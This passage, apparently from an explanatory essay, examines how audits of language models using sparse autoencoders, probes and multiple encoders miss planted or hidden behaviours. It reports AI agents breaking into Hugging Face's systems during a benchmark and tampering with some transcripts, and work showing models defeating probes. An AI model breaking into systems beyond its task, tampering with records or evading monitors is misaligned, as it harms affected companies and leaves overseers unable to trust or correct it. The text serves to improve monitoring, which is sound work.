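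Planted behaviours help find the step where an audit misses a behaviour, because the auditor knows which transcripts contain them. A linear probe trained to tell those transcripts from the rest can check whether the activations carry the information. If they do, running several encoders on the same dictionary helps show whether the dictionary lacks an atom for the behaviour or the SAE's encoder failed to activate it.

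What an audit finds also depends on which layer it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to reward-model bias with an NLA just before the middle of the model, but not with an NLA two thirds of the way through. Anthropic's monitoring SAE read Claude Mythos Preview at about the later depth. That may be the best place for many features, but no encoder can recover information that has disappeared by the layer it reads.

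Running two encoders on the same planted cases makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose an SAE's encoder misses 30 of 300 cases and OMP misses 18, with 12 missed by both. The comparison then depends on the 24 cases that only one encoder missed, 18 missed by the SAE's encoder and 6 by OMP. If the encoders were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

Comparing two encoders' miss rates is fair only if their false-alarm rates are equal, because an encoder can reduce its misses by activating more atoms. The auditor should therefore set a minimum coefficient for each encoder so that both raise the same number of false alarms on ordinary text, and then count the misses.

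A cheaper experiment could supply many more trials. An auditor can take activations from ordinary text, add a known direction and check whether each encoder detects it. Repeating this at several strengths would show how strong the direction must be for each encoder to detect it nine times out of ten. The experiment tests only the encoder if the direction is one of the dictionary's own atoms, but it also tests the dictionary if the direction comes from a linear probe. Neither version tests whether the model would represent a real hidden goal along that direction.

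### Why rare features produce so many false alarms

A detector can look accurate and still produce almost nothing but false alarms if its target is rare. Suppose that a feature is present on one token in 100,000. The detector has a recall of 0.9, so it catches 90% of these tokens, and it falsely reports the feature on one token in 1,000 where it is absent. In 100,000 tokens there will be, on average, 0.9 true alerts and about 100 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

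0.9/(0.9 + 100) = 0.9%

or fewer than one in 100. Raising recall to 100% would barely change this. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000.

The same calculation applies to transcripts. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains a problem, and the monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless transcripts. Again, about 100 of every 101 alerts are false. A 99th-percentile threshold on a single feature flags roughly 1% of harmless transcripts. If an auditor monitors 50 unrelated features at this rate, about 39% of harmless transcripts will trigger at least one alert. This is why Anthropic needed a second pipeline to group and filter its flagged transcripts.

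An auditor can raise the threshold to keep only the strongest activity. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) explain why this can work surprisingly well. They measured how strongly each token's activation pointed along the direction for a known concept. In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens containing a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens without it. But most images containing the concept had at least one token above that level.

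Goldberg and colleagues detected each concept using only the tokens where it activated most strongly. On a text dataset of emotions, this method had an F1 of 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative. On a large set of everyday photographs, the scores were 0.83 and 0.69. Including more than the top 5 to 10% of a concept's activations made detection worse.

These results support Anthropic's choice to record the highest value each feature reaches in a transcript. However, the concepts were fairly ordinary, and all of them had labelled examples. A weak feature might never produce an unusually high value, so the monitor would miss it on every token. The maximum also rises with transcript length, even when the feature's concept is absent. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 per token, a 10,000-token transcript would contain about ten false alarms, so a transcript-level monitor needs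 a much stricter threshold than a token-level one.

Rarity also makes misses hard to find in natural data. In the example with one problem in 10,000 transcripts and a recall of 0.9, a reviewer reading unflagged transcripts at random would have to read about 100,000 to expect to find one missed problem. Reviewing transcripts just below the threshold, or those that a different kind of detector flags, finds misses sooner, but the reviewer can estimate a miss rate from the results only if they know how likely each transcript was to be reviewed.

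### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. The model in the hidden-objective game had 47 odd habits with a single cause, and its training data included documents describing that cause. A natural hidden goal might affect only a few conversations and appear in no document. Fine-tuning may also reuse functions that neurons acquired in earlier training, as it did in one of Shone and Dunlap's case studies, so existing tools may already label the parts of a planted behaviour.

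In another respect the game was unusually hard for an SAE, because its central concept came from an invented study that did not appear in the SAE's generic training text. Deception and concealment are common topics in ordinary text, so a dictionary is more likely to have atoms related to them, even if those atoms detect the topic better than the act. The SAE's failure in the game therefore does not show how often it would miss natural deception, and a success would not have shown this either. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment.

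Planted tests may also leave out models that resist detection. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's recall to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A miss rate measured on behaviours that nobody tried to hide from the detector is weak evidence of how often it would miss behaviours hidden in this way.

Real incidents would be the most convincing test, but only if auditors have kept the right data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated using about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry, their report and OpenAI's give no sign that anybody read the model's activations, and the model was no longer available for questioning. The transcripts were not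 fully reliable, since METR found small-scale tampering by the agents in about 7% of those it evaluated. If the activations had been saved, researchers could have run several encoders on them and checked which ones detected relevant features.

Auditors can also measure the miss rate on cases where a model states something openly. In the blackmail scenario, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found natural examples of evaluation awareness, which revealed misses that the overall detection rate would have hidden. A model that states a suspicion may represent it more strongly than one that stays silent, so the miss rate is probably at least as high on silent cases.

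A planted test is more informative if it varies the factors that might affect detection. An auditor could train the same behaviour into several models, with and without documents that describe it, and vary how often and how strongly it appears. If the miss rate rises steeply as the behaviour becomes rarer or weaker, an average over all the planted cases would be misleading, and the auditor should pay most attention to the hardest ones.

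### What agreement between encoders can show

Encoders that share a dictionary can agree on a wrong answer, as TopK and two-step OMP do on activation B. When the truth is unknown, running several such encoders and finding that they agree on a feature is therefore not enough reason to trust it.

Requiring two encoders to agree can still remove many false alarms if they make different mistakes. In the example of a feature on one token in 100,000, suppose a second encoder also has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both report the feature on 81% of the tokens where it is present. The table shows how the share of alerts that are real depends on how many of the first encoder's false alarms the second one repeats.

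| False alarms repeated by the second encoder | Joint false alarms per 100,000 tokens | Share of joint alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as if independent | 0.1 | 89% |
| 1% | 1 | 45% |
| 10% | 10 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 50 | 1.6% |

Requiring two encoders to agree turns an almost useless alert into a fairly reliable one if their false alarms are independent, but hardly helps if the second encoder repeats half of the first's false alarms. Two encoders with the same dictionary could easily overlap that much, because an atom that blends two features can cause false alarms in both. An auditor can measure the overlap directly by running both encoders on ordinary text and checking the alerts they share.

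Agreement between two encoders can also be used to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many they catch again. Suppose encoder A detects 80 true cases and encoder B detects 60, including 48 of A's 80, or 60%. If B is equally good at finding the cases A missed, B's 60 cases are 60% of the total, so there are 100 cases. Together the encoders found 92, so both missed 8.

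This estimate covers only cases that at least one of the encoders could have found. Suppose another 50 cases have no suitable atom in the dictionary. Neither encoder detects them, so the three counts stay the same and the estimate is still 8 misses, when the true number is 58. Cases that are hard for both encoders, such as those with weak features, cause the same kind of error.

A second dictionary would help, but SAEs trained with different seeds still share their training text, so a feature too rare for one to learn may be too rare for all. Methods that fail for different reasons provide better evidence. Henry quotes Neel Nanda's argument that an imperfect interpretability tool adds value "so long as it has some signal and is de-correlated" from the other safeguards. A linear probe or an NLA does not depend on the SAE's atoms, so it can reveal cases that every encoder for that dictionary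 would miss. But if these methods all read the same layer, they can still all miss what the model represents elsewhere.
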